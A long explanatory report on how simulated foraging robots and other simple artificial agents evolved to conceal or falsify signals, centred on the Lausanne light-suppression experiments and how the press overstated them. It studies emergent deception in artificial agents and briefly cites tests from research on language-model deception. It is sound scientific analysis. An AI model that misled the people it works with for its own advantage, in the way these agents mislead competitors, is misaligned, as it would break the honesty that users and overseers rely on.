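# Deceptive signalling in evolved robots, artificial life and multi-agent reinforcement learning

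## What is a deceptive signal in a simple artificial agent?

Deceptive signalling in artificial agents occurs when a simulated robot, a digital organism or a learning program misleads other agents to its own advantage. The agents are often very simple, with controllers made up of a few dozen numbers. In many cases no one programmed the behaviour, and it appeared because agents that showed it gathered more food or won more games than those that did not. In the best-known case, from Lausanne in Switzerland, foraging robots evolved over hundreds of generations to suppress the light that revealed where their food was.

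Biologists began using such robots because animal signals leave no fossils. Mitri (2009) points out in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* that nobody can watch an animal communication system come into being, but an experimenter can repeatedly evolve a population of robots from scratch. Most of the vocabulary also comes from biology.

### Cues and signals

Animals give away information all the time without being adapted to do so. *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) gives the example of human sweat, which contains chemicals that attract disease-carrying mosquitoes, though the person gains nothing from attracting them. Biologists call information given away as a by-product of doing something else a cue. A signal is a behaviour or bodily feature that evolved because of its effect on those that perceive it. In agents that learn instead of evolving,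 a behaviour is a signal if training kept it because of its effect on the agents that perceived it. The agent that emits a signal or cue is the sender, and the agent that perceives it and may respond is the receiver.

Cues can turn into signals. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the textbook example of a dog's bared teeth. Bared teeth predicted a bite, so selection favoured opponents that noticed them and could flee or threaten back before the attack. Once opponents responded, baring the teeth had an effect of its own, and it evolved into a separate threat display. This solves an old puzzle about how communication starts. A signal does nothing for its sender until somebody responds to it, and no response can evolve to a signal that does not yet exist. Because a cue exists before the signal does, a response to the cue can evolve first.

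Cues can also be faked. An injured bird's behaviour is a cue to predators that the bird is easy prey. Mitri notes that if predators regularly go for such birds, a healthy parent can come to feign injury and draw the predator away from its young. The false signal exploits a response that predators already have. De Framond, Brumm and colleagues (2022), in *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution*, found records of this display in 285 species from 52 families, spread so widely over the family tree of birds that it probably evolved several times.

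### Concealment and falsification

The broken-wing display is falsification, because it points the receiver towards something untrue. Concealment withholds or blurs information that the receiver could have used. For example, *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee that heard a rival coming up noisily from behind and worked its lips and face until its fear grin was gone before turning round. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, similarly distinguish crypsis, where the predator never picks the prey out from its background, from tricks that work after the predator has detected something.

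Biologists disagree about whether concealment can count as deception. Searcy and Nowicki attribute to the biologist Marc Hauser the view that an animal deceives if it gains by staying silent where animals of its kind typically signal. They are not convinced. They imagine an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet about smaller finds. Receivers would like to hear about the smaller finds too, but the meaning of the call hasn't changed, and the sender has broken no convention.

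That objection works well where a convention exists and stays intact. It is weaker for a robot whose light happens to glow near food. If other robots have evolved to follow the glow, and some individuals then stop glowing while they feed, the association that receivers depend on weakens, and they go elsewhere because the area near the food is dark. So there is good reason to include silence in the definition, provided that each case makes clear whether the agent hid information or falsified it.

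### A working definition

Searcy and Nowicki build their definition of deception on an earlier one by the psychologist Robert Mitchell. It has three conditions:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a sender.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

Let Y be an alarm call and X a nearby predator. The call "means" predator only in the sense that callers usually produce it when a predator is nearby and hearers respond by fleeing, which is appropriate if there is one. A bird that calls when there is no predator, and then feeds alone where the others had been, meets all three conditions. Searcy and Nowicki added the condition that the sender benefits because, without it, a bird that calls by mistake would count as a deceiver.

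From here on, an artificial agent's signal or silence counts as deceptive when it leads receivers to respond as if something untrue were the case, this benefits the sender, and the benefit explains why the behaviour persists. The last condition excludes luck, as when a robot with a randomly wired controller flashes at the wrong moment and benefits once. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey concerned mainly with language models, proposes tests that also work well for simpler agents. The signal should become more frequent as it becomes more useful to the sender, it should recur in similar situations, and interventions should show that it changes what receivers do. With robots, the intervention can be as simple as blinding the receivers and checking whether the sender's advantage disappears.

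The survey's formal definition doesn't appeal to intention, but it fits these agents badly in one respect. It compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, and it is hard to say what a network of a few dozen connections believes. The state of the world, such as whether there was food at that spot, is a safer standard.

In her thesis, Mitri uses the word more narrowly, calling a signal deceptive only if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that never perceived it. By that standard, the Lausanne robots hid information but did not deceive. People disagree about such cases partly because they use different baselines, and Mitri's is reasonable. A receiver can do worse than it would have with an honest cue, but no worse than if it had not perceived the signal.

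Many philosophers have a different objection to calling such signals deceptive, because they take deception to require an intention to produce a false belief. *Catch me if you can* summarises Mitchell's levels of deception in a discussion of dodging mice. The lowest level is innate mimicry that is always on display. The second is an innate response to a particular stimulus, such as a mouse freezing at the smell of a predator. The third is behaviour learned by conditioning, and the highest is behaviour performed in order to deceive. An evolved robot that switches off its light near food fits the second level, and an agent trained by reward fits the third. Whether anything below the highest level should be called deception is a question to settle near the end of the report, after the cases have been described.

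### Evolving a controller

An evolutionary algorithm breeds solutions instead of designing them. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes one of the simplest examples, in which small two-wheeled robots evolved to drive round a maze without hitting the walls.

Each robot had eight distance sensors. These fed a neural controller, a small network that multiplied each sensor reading by a connection strength and added up the results to set the speed and direction of each wheel. The robot's genome was a bit string encoding the connection strengths. In the first generation the bits were random, so the robots drove randomly. The experimenters scored every robot with a fitness function, a formula that measured how efficiently the robot moved through the maze. Selection picked the genomes with the highest scores as parents. Crossover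 combined two parents by exchanging stretches of their bit strings, mutation changed a few bits at random, and the resulting genomes controlled the next generation of robots. Each population had 80 individuals, and within a hundred generations most of the robots drove without collisions.

The robots also evolved behaviours that the fitness function did not specify. It did not favour either direction of travel, yet the best robots all drove with the side carrying six of their eight sensors in front, because those that went the other way hit more corners. They settled at about half of their top speed, and another hundred generations did not make them faster. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot could not detect a wall in time, and slower robots left more copies of their genomes.

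### Learning from reward among other learners

Reinforcement learning changes an agent in the course of training, without any breeding. The agent acts by a policy, a function that takes what the agent observes and returns a probability for each available action. The environment returns a reward, a number, after some or all of the actions. In its simplest form the training rule is

θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

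where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, aₜ is the action taken at time t on observation oₜ, Gₜ is the total reward collected from that moment on, and α is a small step size. In words: run the policy, see how much reward followed each action, and shift the probabilities towards the actions that more reward followed.

When several agents share an environment, each faces others that are also changing, so an action that once worked may stop working after opponents adapt. In competitive games, researchers often use self-play, which trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. They include earlier copies to prevent a strategy from succeeding merely because it exploits a quirk of the latest opponent. Floreano and Keller describe a similar precaution in an experiment that evolved predator and prey robots together, in which each predator faced the best prey of the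 previous five generations.

Neither the training rule nor a fitness function for driving or foraging refers to whether another agent ends up with accurate information about the world. If misleading a receiver brings in more food, the genome spreads, and if it brings in more reward, the action becomes more probable. The same procedure produces honest signals when those bring in more food or reward.

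### When misleading pays

Suppose a robot (the finder) finds food and glows as a by-product. A second robot (the receiver) sees the glow and comes over, the two jostle for the food, and each collects 8 units. If the finder had not glowed, it would have collected 10 units, and the receiver, searching elsewhere, would have collected only 2. These numbers are invented for illustration. The receiver gains by approaching, but the finder gains if the receiver stays away. The robots therefore have a conflict of interest, meaning that they do best from different responses to the same signal.

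If the two robots are unrelated and selection ranks individuals, dark finders outscore glowing ones and darkness spreads. Once every finder is dark, a robot that glowed alone would get 8 units instead of 10. Darkness is then an equilibrium, meaning that no robot gains by changing its strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be worse for everyone than the alternative. If every robot is finder and searcher equally often, robots average 8 units in a glowing population and 6 in a dark one. The population still ends up dark, because at each step a robot scored more by staying dark than it would have by glowing.

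Whether glowing spreads also depends on relatedness, which in the robot experiments means the probability that a signal's receiver is a genetic copy of its sender. Mitri calculates it from the group's composition. In a group of *n* robots where type *i* makes up a share *xᵢ*, a robot of that type has a copy of itself as receiver with probability (*n*·*xᵢ* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and relatedness is the average of this probability over all robots. If six of eight robots are identical and the other two are each unique, the probability is 5/7 for each of the six and zero for the other two, so relatedness is 0.54. In the invented example, a glowing finder loses 2 units and the receiver gains 6. On the simplest version of kin selection, which counts a benefit to a copy as a benefit to the genome, glowing spreads when relatedness is above one third, because 6 times the relatedness then exceeds 2.

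The level of selection also matters. The procedure may rank individuals, or it may rank whole groups and let the best groups reproduce. A glowing pair collects 16 units and a dark pair 12, so selection between groups favours the glow even among unrelated robots. Biologists long disagreed about the level at which selection acts in animals. Searcy and Nowicki write that early students of behaviour often assumed signals serve the good of the species, until critics in the 1960s and 1970s persuaded most of the field that selection acts mainly on individuals. In a robot experiment, the experimenter chooses the level of selection and can run the same task both ways.

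Selection also acts on receivers. Smit describes a population in which threats are always honest and opponents always retreat from them. A cheater that threatens every time, whatever it is going to do next, wins every contest and spreads. But as cheaters multiply, retreating becomes a poor response, and individuals that ignore the threat start to do better. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, therefore expect signals at equilibrium to be reliable on average, meaning that they predict the state of the world receivers use them to infer well enough that responding is better than ignoring them. On this account, deception depends on signals being mostly honest.

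The predator and prey robots that Floreano and Keller describe kept cycling through strategies without reaching an equilibrium. At one stage the prey raced along the walls at full speed, and the predators evolved to back up against a wall and wait. A predator's body reflected less infrared light than the white wall behind it, so the prey's sensors detected it too late. This comes close to concealment, although predators were selected only for catching prey quickly. Later the prey evolved to spin in place, which made it harder for a predator to approach from a side without sensors.

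### Specified and emergent deception

If the ambushing predators are deceptive at all, their deception is emergent, meaning that the objective rewarded only an ordinary outcome and the misleading behaviour arose as a way of achieving it. In specified deception, the designer makes misleading an observer part of the objective, for example by rewarding an agent whenever an observer guesses its destination wrongly, or by instructing a path planner to keep its goal ambiguous for as long as possible. Chen and colleagues draw much the same distinction between deception that arises from training incentives and "deceptive reinforcement learning", which builds deception in directly.

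An agent rewarded for an observer's mistakes can be expected to cause them, so the interesting findings are how many it causes and how much extra time or distance this takes. Its deception is little evidence of what agents with ordinary goals will do. Emergent deception, by contrast, is evidence that ordinary goals can be enough to produce misleading behaviour, at least under the conditions of that experiment.

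Even when deception is "emergent", the designer helps create the conditions for it. The designer gave the robots a light and a way of seeing it, made food scarce enough to fight over, and decided whether to rank individuals or groups. An intermediate case is rewarding an agent for its opponent's losses, which does not explicitly reward deception but encourages it much more directly than a reward for food does.

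## How did foraging robots evolve to hide their food?

The Lausanne robots scored points only for time spent near food and lost points only for time spent near poison. Emitting light did not count toward the score, yet after about fifty generations the robots glowed less at the food than anywhere else. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) traces how this happened. Sara Mitri and Dario Floreano worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), and Laurent Keller is an evolutionary biologist at the University of Lausanne.

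### The arena and the controller

Ten robots at a time foraged in an arena measuring 3 metres by 3 metres. Food stood near one corner and poison near the opposite one, and both gave off the same red light. A robot could see both lights from anywhere in the arena, but could not tell which was which until it drove onto the paper disc underneath one of them. The disc was grey for food and black for poison, and sensors on the robot's underside detected the colour. A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 steps, and a robot gained a point for each step at the food and lost one for each step at the poison.

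Every robot had a camera with a 360-degree view and a ring around its body that could glow blue. Glowing did not reduce its score. The controller received only the amounts of red and blue in the camera image, so a dark robot was practically invisible to the others except where it blocked the food's red light.

The controller had 11 inputs, which Mitri lists in her thesis, and 3 outputs. Eight inputs were camera readings, one red and one blue for each quadrant of the image. Two came from the floor sensors, one for food and one for poison. These jumped to 1 on contact and shrank by 5% per step after the robot left the disc, giving it a memory that halved about every 0.7 seconds. The last input was a constant. Every input fed directly into every output, making 33 connections. Two outputs drove the left and right tracks, and the third turned on the blue light whenever its total was above zero.

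In such a network, a robot can hide food if the connection from its food sensor to its light is strongly negative. Contact with food then pushes the total below zero, and the light goes out. The robot doesn't need to detect whether other robots are nearby or represent what they know.

The genome had 264 bits, 8 for each connection strength. In each generation, Mitri and her colleagues ran 100 groups of ten robots through ten trials each, ranked all 1,000 robots by individual score, and kept the best 200 as parents. They recombined the parents' genomes, flipped each bit with a probability of 1%, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random, so groupmates were unrelated. They evolved 20 independent lines for 500 generations, starting each from new random genomes.

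The robots evolved entirely in a physics simulation. Evolving a single line with real robots in one arena would have taken 500,000 minutes, nearly a year of continuous running, and all 20 lines would have taken about 19 years. Mitri reports that when the team later loaded genomes from the simulation into physical robots, the robots behaved the same way.

### How the light became a cue

The first robots moved and emitted blue light at random. Once selection had favoured robots that stayed at the food, their light made that area brighter than the rest of the arena, even though they still emitted it at random. A searching robot could then tell two identical red lights apart, because the one with more blue light around it was probably the food.

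To isolate this effect, the team first ran a version in which the robots had no control over their lights. Each robot glowed with a probability of one half at every step, whatever its genome, so the light was purely a cue. In every generation after the second, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere. After generation 9, the robots were also consistently attracted to blue light. To test for attraction, the team placed a robot diagonally across from a stationary, glowing one, 35 cm away along each axis, and let it drive for ten steps. Ending up closer along both axes counted as attraction, and farther along both as repulsion. A robot's response score was the number of attractions minus the number of repulsions, divided by the number of tests. From generation 9 onwards, it averaged 0.2.

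Attraction to the light created a conflict of interest. At most eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and robots sometimes pushed each other away from it. A robot that glowed while feeding therefore drew in unrelated competitors.

In the second experiment, the robots' own controllers switched their lights on and off. For the first three generations, the robots still glowed about half the time in every part of the arena. The information blue light gave about the food rose quickly and peaked in generation 16, at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then fell steeply until about generation 46. From generation 53 onwards, robots glowed less near the food than near the poison. In all but one of those generations, they also glowed less near the food than in the rest of the arena.

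The receivers' attraction to blue light rose until generation 36, twenty generations after the information in the light had peaked, and then began to decline. This makes sense because following the light helped a robot as long as the light predicted food better than chance.

The lights dimmed most at the food, which counts against the idea that robots simply lost a behaviour they had no use for. Glowing did not itself lower a robot's score, so robots gained nothing directly by stopping. The evidence that crowding drove the change is less direct. Mitri and colleagues infer it from the limited space around the food and from the lower scores of robots that glowed while feeding, but they report no run with a food source big enough for all ten robots.

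### Measuring the information

The scale from 0 to 1 is an index based on a searching robot's camera images. At each step before the robot reaches the food, the analysis ranks the four quadrants of the image from most blue light to least and records which one contains the food. Over many steps this gives four shares, p₁ to p₄, where p₁ is the share of steps in which the food lay in the quadrant with the most blue light. If the light is unrelated to the food's location, each share is one quarter.

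The remaining uncertainty about the food's direction is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Here −ln p measures how surprising an outcome of probability p is, so H is the average surprise. It is zero if the food always lies in the quadrant of the same rank. It reaches its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39, if all four ranks are equally likely. The index is the fraction of this maximum that the light removes:

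I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

Suppose the food is in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. Then

H = 0.52 × 0.654 + 3 × 0.16 × 1.833 ≈ 1.220

I = (1.386 − 1.220) / 1.386 ≈ 0.12

This value of 0.12 equals the peak in the experiment, although many other sets of shares would also produce it. A value this small can therefore mean that a robot heading for the brightest quadrant goes the right way about twice as often as one that picks a quadrant at random.

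The index measures how well blue light predicts the food's location, whether the light is brighter towards the food or away from it. If the food were in the *dimmest* quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, the index would again be 0.12, but robots that drove towards the light would usually go the wrong way. If the food were always in the dimmest quadrant, the index would be 1. The index also includes steps at which a robot sees no blue light, so it can fall because robots glow less or because where they glow reveals less about the food's location.

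The fall after generation 16 therefore shows that robots gave away less information, but not whether the remaining light was honest. The receivers' behaviour suggests that it mostly was. From generation 36 to the end, their response to blue light averaged 0.06, which is weak but reliably above zero. This attraction would probably not have persisted for hundreds of generations if the light usually led robots away from food.

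### Why some robots kept glowing

Hiding the food never became universal. Over the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never glowed near the food, but 11.2% glowed there more than half the time.

Mitri and her colleagues attribute this to a feedback. Glowing at the food harms a robot only if other robots respond to the light. As more robots stopped glowing there, blue light carried less information, so attraction to it weakened. A robot that still glowed while feeding then lost less by doing so, and selection against glowing weakened. Mutation kept producing robots that glowed, and the population settled where selection removed them about as fast as mutation produced them, which geneticists call mutation-selection balance.

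In the simplest textbook model, a harmful variant that arises by mutation with probability *u* per generation and reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction *s* settles at a frequency of about *u*/*s*. If *u* is 1% and *s* is 20%, about 5% of the population carries the variant. If *s* drops to 5%, about 20% does. In the robots, *s* shrinks as glowing becomes rare and receivers stop responding to it, so the last few glowing robots lose almost no offspring.

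The direct evidence for this feedback is modest. In each generation, the team estimated how strongly selection acted against glowing near the food and compared this with how strongly the robots were attracted to light. The two were positively correlated, as predicted, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 lines.

A further experiment cut the rates of mutation and crossover to a hundredth from generation 250 onwards. (With such low rates from the start, the population had too little variation to evolve good foraging.) Robots then glowed near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, so mutation explains part of the leftover light, but probably not all of it. The textbook model predicts that a hundredfold cut in mutation should eventually reduce glowing a hundredfold if *s* is constant, or tenfold if *s* shrinks in proportion to the glowing. Selection may by then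 have been so weak that 250 generations were too few to remove the glowing robots already present, or chance may have mattered more than selection.

The same cut had no significant effect on the information index or on attraction to the light. With fewer harmful mutations the robots foraged better, so more of them crowded around the food, which made up for each one glowing less. The food disc covered 2.4% of the floor, and by Mitri's figures the most successful robots spent at least 29% of their time on it, so they were about sixteen times as dense there as elsewhere. At that density, a robot can glow much less often while feeding than while searching and still help make the food the brightest patch on the floor.

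Some cues are harder to suppress than a robot's light. Mitri and her colleagues give the example of a small rodent, which cannot cross a forest floor silently even though the noise helps owls find it. Selection can still change how the rodent moves and which surfaces it avoids.

### Headlines about lying robots

The paper is about "information suppression" and never says that the robots lie, but journalists used stronger language. Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* mentioned HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, and Strickland (2009) called the robots "greedy deception-bots" in *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive*. EPFL's own news page, *Online article on Technology Review*, referred readers to an article headlined "Robots 'Evolve' the Ability to Deceive".

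The first robots had random genomes, so there was no convention of honest signalling for later robots to abandon. Popular Science (2009) probably gave the most misleading account of the experiment, reporting that the experimenters had programmed the first robots to switch on their lights at the food to help the others.

The data don't support the claim, also made in Popular Science, that a third of the robots evolved an aversion to the light in order to look for the "liars", or Strickland's claim that a few came to avoid blue light on the principle that a flashing robot must be far from food. About a third of the robots (32.6%) did have a response score below zero. But Mitri found that robots with scores from −0.29 to 0.37, which covers 97.7% of them, collected about as much food as the best. Mild aversion brought no detectable advantage, so it looks like random variation that weak selection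 didn't remove. Some robots with scores below zero may have had no real aversion, because each score came from 100 tests and any value below zero counted.

The other 2.3% were strongly attracted to blue light or strongly repelled by it, and they scored close to zero. Mitri uses them to explain why unrelated robots with working lights did slightly worse overall than robots with their lights disabled. This explanation seems incomplete, because such a small group lowers the average by only about 2%, while the gap was 4.7% in the team's 2007 experiment, which used the same selection scheme.

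Other accounts were more careful. *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) gets the sequence of events right despite its headline, though it places the robots in a Swiss laboratory and doesn't mention that they evolved in simulation. *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (Zyga, 2009) mentions the simulation and quotes Mitri's caution that the team does not equate its robots with any animal. Zyga presents the results as hypotheses for biologists to test, such as the idea that weak selection explains why moths of a single species vary so much in their camouflage.

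The robots deceived each other if deception includes concealment, but "lie" suggests falsification, and the 2009 results give little support for that. The main change was that robots dimmed their lights at the food. They also kept glowing away from the food, where their light could draw other robots to the wrong place, but light left over from random glowing would look much the same as light that selection had kept because it misled.

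### When the sender gains from being understood

The robots' cue faded because it put senders at a disadvantage. A cue can instead grow stronger if the sender benefits when the receiver finds food. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, including Floreano and Keller, 2023) showed this with even simpler simulated agents. Displaced communication is communication about something that is not present, such as the honeybee's dance about distant flowers.

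Each trial involved a sender and a receiver on a circular track with a nest and five foraging sites, one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food, and it could signal to the receiver only while both were in the nest. A trial lasted 100 steps, and the pair's score was the share of the last 20 that the receiver spent at the site with food, so the two had no conflict of interest. Bernard and his colleagues evolved 40 populations of 1,000 pairs for 25,000 generations. Pairs that could communicate reached a score of 0.47, while those that could not scored about 0.2, which is what a receiver gets by always going to the same site.

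The timing of the sender's signal conveyed the food's location. A sender that found food close to the nest came back sooner, so its signal started earlier and lasted longer. Shifting the start of the signal lowered scores in 38 of the 40 populations, and forcing the sender to stay in the nest once it had entered, which removed differences in duration, lowered them in 21. The designers had made the signal's strength adjustable and expected senders to use it to indicate the location, but none of the populations did. Replacing the signal with one whose strength was the same for every food location did not change scores.

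The return time began as a cue, and receivers evolved to use it almost at once. On average, a population's score rose above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after senders' timing first varied with the location of the food. To test whether populations could evolve to signal by strength instead, Bernard and colleagues removed the timing cue by making senders move at a constant speed in one direction. These populations did evolve to signal by strength and ended with a higher score of 0.51, but they took on average 42 times as many generations to get above 0.2. No population that started with timing switched to signalling by strength, because changing only the sender or only the receiver would have broken their existing communication, and the score would have fallen before it could rise.

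Bernard and his colleagues see this as support for ritualization, in which a movement loses its original function and becomes a signal. The parallel is imperfect because senders were not rewarded for reaching food themselves, and their movements had no earlier function to lose. The foraging robots fit ritualization better in this respect, since staying at the food raised their scores before any other robot responded to their light.

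## When did the robots evolve false signals, and when reliable ones?

The robots that evolved to hide their food were unrelated to their groupmates and had to outscore them to reproduce. When either condition changed, robots of the same design evolved reliable signals. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, two years before the study of information suppression. They also reported that unrelated, competing robots evolved "deceptive" signals, but the later experiments only partly support that description.

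### Four ways of breeding the same robots

Floreano and colleagues used the same arena, food and poison as in the 2009 experiment, and the same blue light, which carried no fitness penalty. They varied relatedness and the level of selection. Each group consisted of either ten clones (relatedness 1) or ten randomly assigned robots (relatedness 0). The parents of the next generation were either the best 200 of 1,000 individuals or all the robots in the best 20 of 100 groups. For each of the four combinations, the team evolved 20 populations for 500 generations. As a control, they evolved another 20 with the blue lights disabled.

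Each combination has to be compared with its own control because the breeding scheme affected foraging even without lights. Clones selected by group did best, and unrelated robots selected by group did worst, probably because choosing a whole group of unrelated robots keeps its poor foragers along with its good ones. In her thesis, Mitri reports that working lights raised performance by 7.1% to 16.7% in three of the combinations and lowered it by 4.7% in the fourth, unrelated robots selected individually.

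Among clones selected by group, robots in 12 of the 20 populations glowed mainly at the food, and robots in the other 8 glowed mainly at the poison. Receivers evolved to approach blue light in all 12 food-signalling populations and to avoid it in 7 of the 8 poison-signalling ones. Both conventions were reliable, but food-signalling populations scored 32% higher on average (259.6 against 197.0). To explain the difference, Floreano and colleagues suggest that a robot at the food can glow for as long as it feeds, and that its light remains visible when feeding robots block the food's own red light. A robot that stays at the poison to warn others loses a point at every step.

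None of these populations changed its signalling convention in the last 200 generations. In a group that signalled poison, a robot that began to glow at the food would have driven its groupmates away from the food. Bernard and colleagues later encountered the same obstacle in their displaced-communication experiment.

Either high relatedness or group selection was enough for robots to evolve reliable signals. Clones evolved them even when selected individually, because a robot drawn to the food carried the same genome as the one that attracted it. Unrelated robots evolved them when selected by group, because whatever the newcomer ate counted towards the group's score. The poison signal was much weaker in these two combinations, though. Robots glowed for 18.3% and 24.0% of their time at the poison, compared with 82.3% among clones selected by group. Four of these populations switched from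 poison-signalling to food-signalling in the last 200 generations, perhaps because robots lose less by abandoning a weak convention.

### Were the signals false?

In the remaining combination, robots in all 20 populations tended to glow when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20, they still approached blue light, which seems strange because the light marked the wrong place.

Floreano and colleagues proposed that receivers first evolved to approach the light while it was still a cue to the food, and that senders then evolved to glow elsewhere "as a deceptive strategy for decreasing competition near the food".

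The team tested only the first step, by making robots glow at random, and published the data only in the 2009 study. The evidence for the second step was that attraction to blue light declined over the last 200 generations. Attraction would decline if the light were misleading receivers, but also if it had merely stopped being useful.

The team's scoring method leaves the same question open. According to their supplement, Floreano and colleagues took the share of time at the food that a robot spent glowing and subtracted the same share at the poison. Suppose, using invented figures, that robots start out glowing 50% of the time everywhere, for a score of zero, and end up glowing 10% of the time at the food and 40% at the poison. The score is now −0.3, which counts as signalling at the poison, although the robots glow less than their ancestors did in both places and the drop is just larger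 at the food.

The 2009 robots did much the same, and the light they still emitted remained a weak cue to the food's location. If emitting light away from the food had worked as a lure, selection should have preserved it.

A robot also gains less by luring competitors away from food than by going dark. A robot that goes dark while feeding keeps competitors away from the food it is eating. One that glows far from the food may also keep them away, but this helps the robots feeding at the time. The glowing robot gains only if the food is still less crowded when it arrives. So one would expect selection to favour concealment much more strongly than falsification here.

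Mitri's wording changed accordingly, from "deceptive signaling" in the 2007 paper's list of results to "communication that decreases performance of receivers" in the matching thesis chapter.

The 4.7% loss is harder to reconcile with her view that the robots did not deceive each other, because these groups did worse than groups without lights, the baseline in her own definition.

### Relatedness in smaller steps

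Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, found a similar loss with a different control. They used groups of eight robots, of which six could feed at once, and always selected robots individually. They varied relatedness by mixing clones with other robots, so that seven clones and one outsider, for example, gave a relatedness of 0.75. They evolved 30 populations at each relatedness value (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1).

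The measure of reliability was the information index from 2009, but it now excluded moments when a robot saw no blue light. This kept the index from falling just because robots glowed less often.

Reliability and foraging performance both rose with relatedness, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.64, and were correlated with each other at 0.84. As relatedness increased, robots glowed more at the food and less at the poison and elsewhere. Performance levelled off at high relatedness, with no significant difference between 0.75 and 1. Mitri and her colleagues explain the trend by kin selection, since in a more closely related group more of a signal's benefit goes to copies of the sender's genome.

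In a control experiment where the robots could glow but could not see blue light, the correlation between relatedness and performance fell to 0.12 and was no longer significant. So relatedness improved foraging through its effect on communication, not because groups of clones are easier to breed.

The blind populations also provide a baseline for how much information the light carries when no receiver can respond to it. The light was less reliable than this baseline among unrelated robots that could see, which is good evidence that selection had acted against the cue.

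This result is weaker evidence that selection had produced false signals. The index also rises when light consistently points *away* from the food, so a population full of effective lures should have scored high. Unrelated robots scored low, which suggests that their light gave receivers little information about where the food was or wasn't. Some glowing away from the food may have helped to offset the brightness of the crowd around it, but that would be a form of concealment, because it blurs a cue.

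Unrelated robots that could see also foraged worse than blind ones. Mitri and her colleagues attribute this to the loss of information that light inadvertently provided in the blind populations. That loss explains why the signals were less reliable but not why the robots foraged worse, because blind robots could not have used the information.

Mutation offers another possible explanation. Eight of a robot's connections, encoded in 64 bits, run from the blue-light inputs to the tracks. At a mutation rate of 1% per bit, an offspring gets an average of 0.64 mutations in this part of its genome. These are harmless if the robot is blind or if no robot lights up, but they can send a sighted robot the wrong way. The benefit of a useful signal outweighs this harm among related robots but not among unrelated ones. On this account, sighted robots could do worse even if no signal had evolved to mislead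 them. A more direct test for false signalling would be to switch off only the lights that robots show away from the food and see whether other robots then reach the food sooner.

### Counting signals

Biologists can rarely record what an animal perceives, so they often use the frequency of signals as a proxy for reliability. The robots let Mitri and colleagues test this practice. Reliability clearly correlated with relatedness, but how often the robots glowed overall did not correlate significantly with it. Two populations can glow equally often even if one glows only at the food and the other glows everywhere.

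They also ran a version in which robots lost 0.04 points for each step they spent glowing, compared with the 1 point they earned for each step at the food. Frequency then did rise with relatedness, with a correlation of 0.48, presumably because the penalty discouraged glowing that brought no benefit. The table shows how well frequency and reliability predicted foraging performance among the 30 populations at each relatedness value, with the points lost directly to glowing added back.

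| Relatedness | Free light: frequency | Free light: reliability | Costly light: frequency | Costly light: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | −0.2 (not significant) | −0.37 | above 0.41 |
| 0.25 | not significant | above 0.6 | −0.45 | −0.35 (not significant) |
| 0.54 | not significant | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |
| 0.75 | not significant | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |
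| 1 | 0.88 | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |

More frequent glowing went with worse foraging among unrelated robots but better foraging among clones, so knowing only how often robots glowed was not enough to predict how well they foraged. Among clones (relatedness 1), though, frequency predicted performance very well. When light was free, reliability was a significantly better predictor than frequency only at relatedness 0.54 and 0.75. With costly light at relatedness 0.25, reliability was negatively correlated with performance, though the correlation just missed significance. The 2011 paper's conclusion that the correlation was positive whatever the cost of signalling is therefore too strong.

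The problem arises in studies of animals. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls when relatives are nearby. Researchers have taken both as signs of honest signalling, although the frequency changes in opposite directions. Mitri and her colleagues point out that loud begging wins food for the caller at its nestmates' expense, whereas an alarm call mostly benefits others.

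### Poor signals without a conflict

A signalling system can also work poorly for receivers when signallers have no reason to deceive them. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) evolved 20 populations of robots in which every group consisted of 20 clones. There was food but no poison, and a robot could detect the food only from directly above it. Robots could glow blue or green.

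After 1,000 generations, robots in every population used one colour to mark the food. In 11 populations that was the only signal. In the other 9, searching robots also showed the second colour, in effect marking places without food. Robots in one-signal populations did better, spending 19.6% of their time on the food, compared with 16.8% in two-signal populations.

The two kinds of population had the same environment and selection scheme, but chance differences in mutation and recombination made them diverge within the first ten generations. Blocking the second colour lowered performance in the two-signal populations in every generation after the first, so robots depended on it almost from the start. The 12 food-signalling and 8 poison-signalling populations of 2007 may have diverged in a similar way. Showing that a signalling system leaves receivers worse off than some alternative is therefore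 not enough to show deception, or even a conflict of interest.

Wischmann and colleagues then paired every population with every other, placing ten robots from each in an arena together. Performance fell by 43.6% in the one-signal populations but by only 16.1% in the two-signal ones. The two-signal populations now performed better, spending 14% of their time on the food, compared with 11.1% for the one-signal populations.

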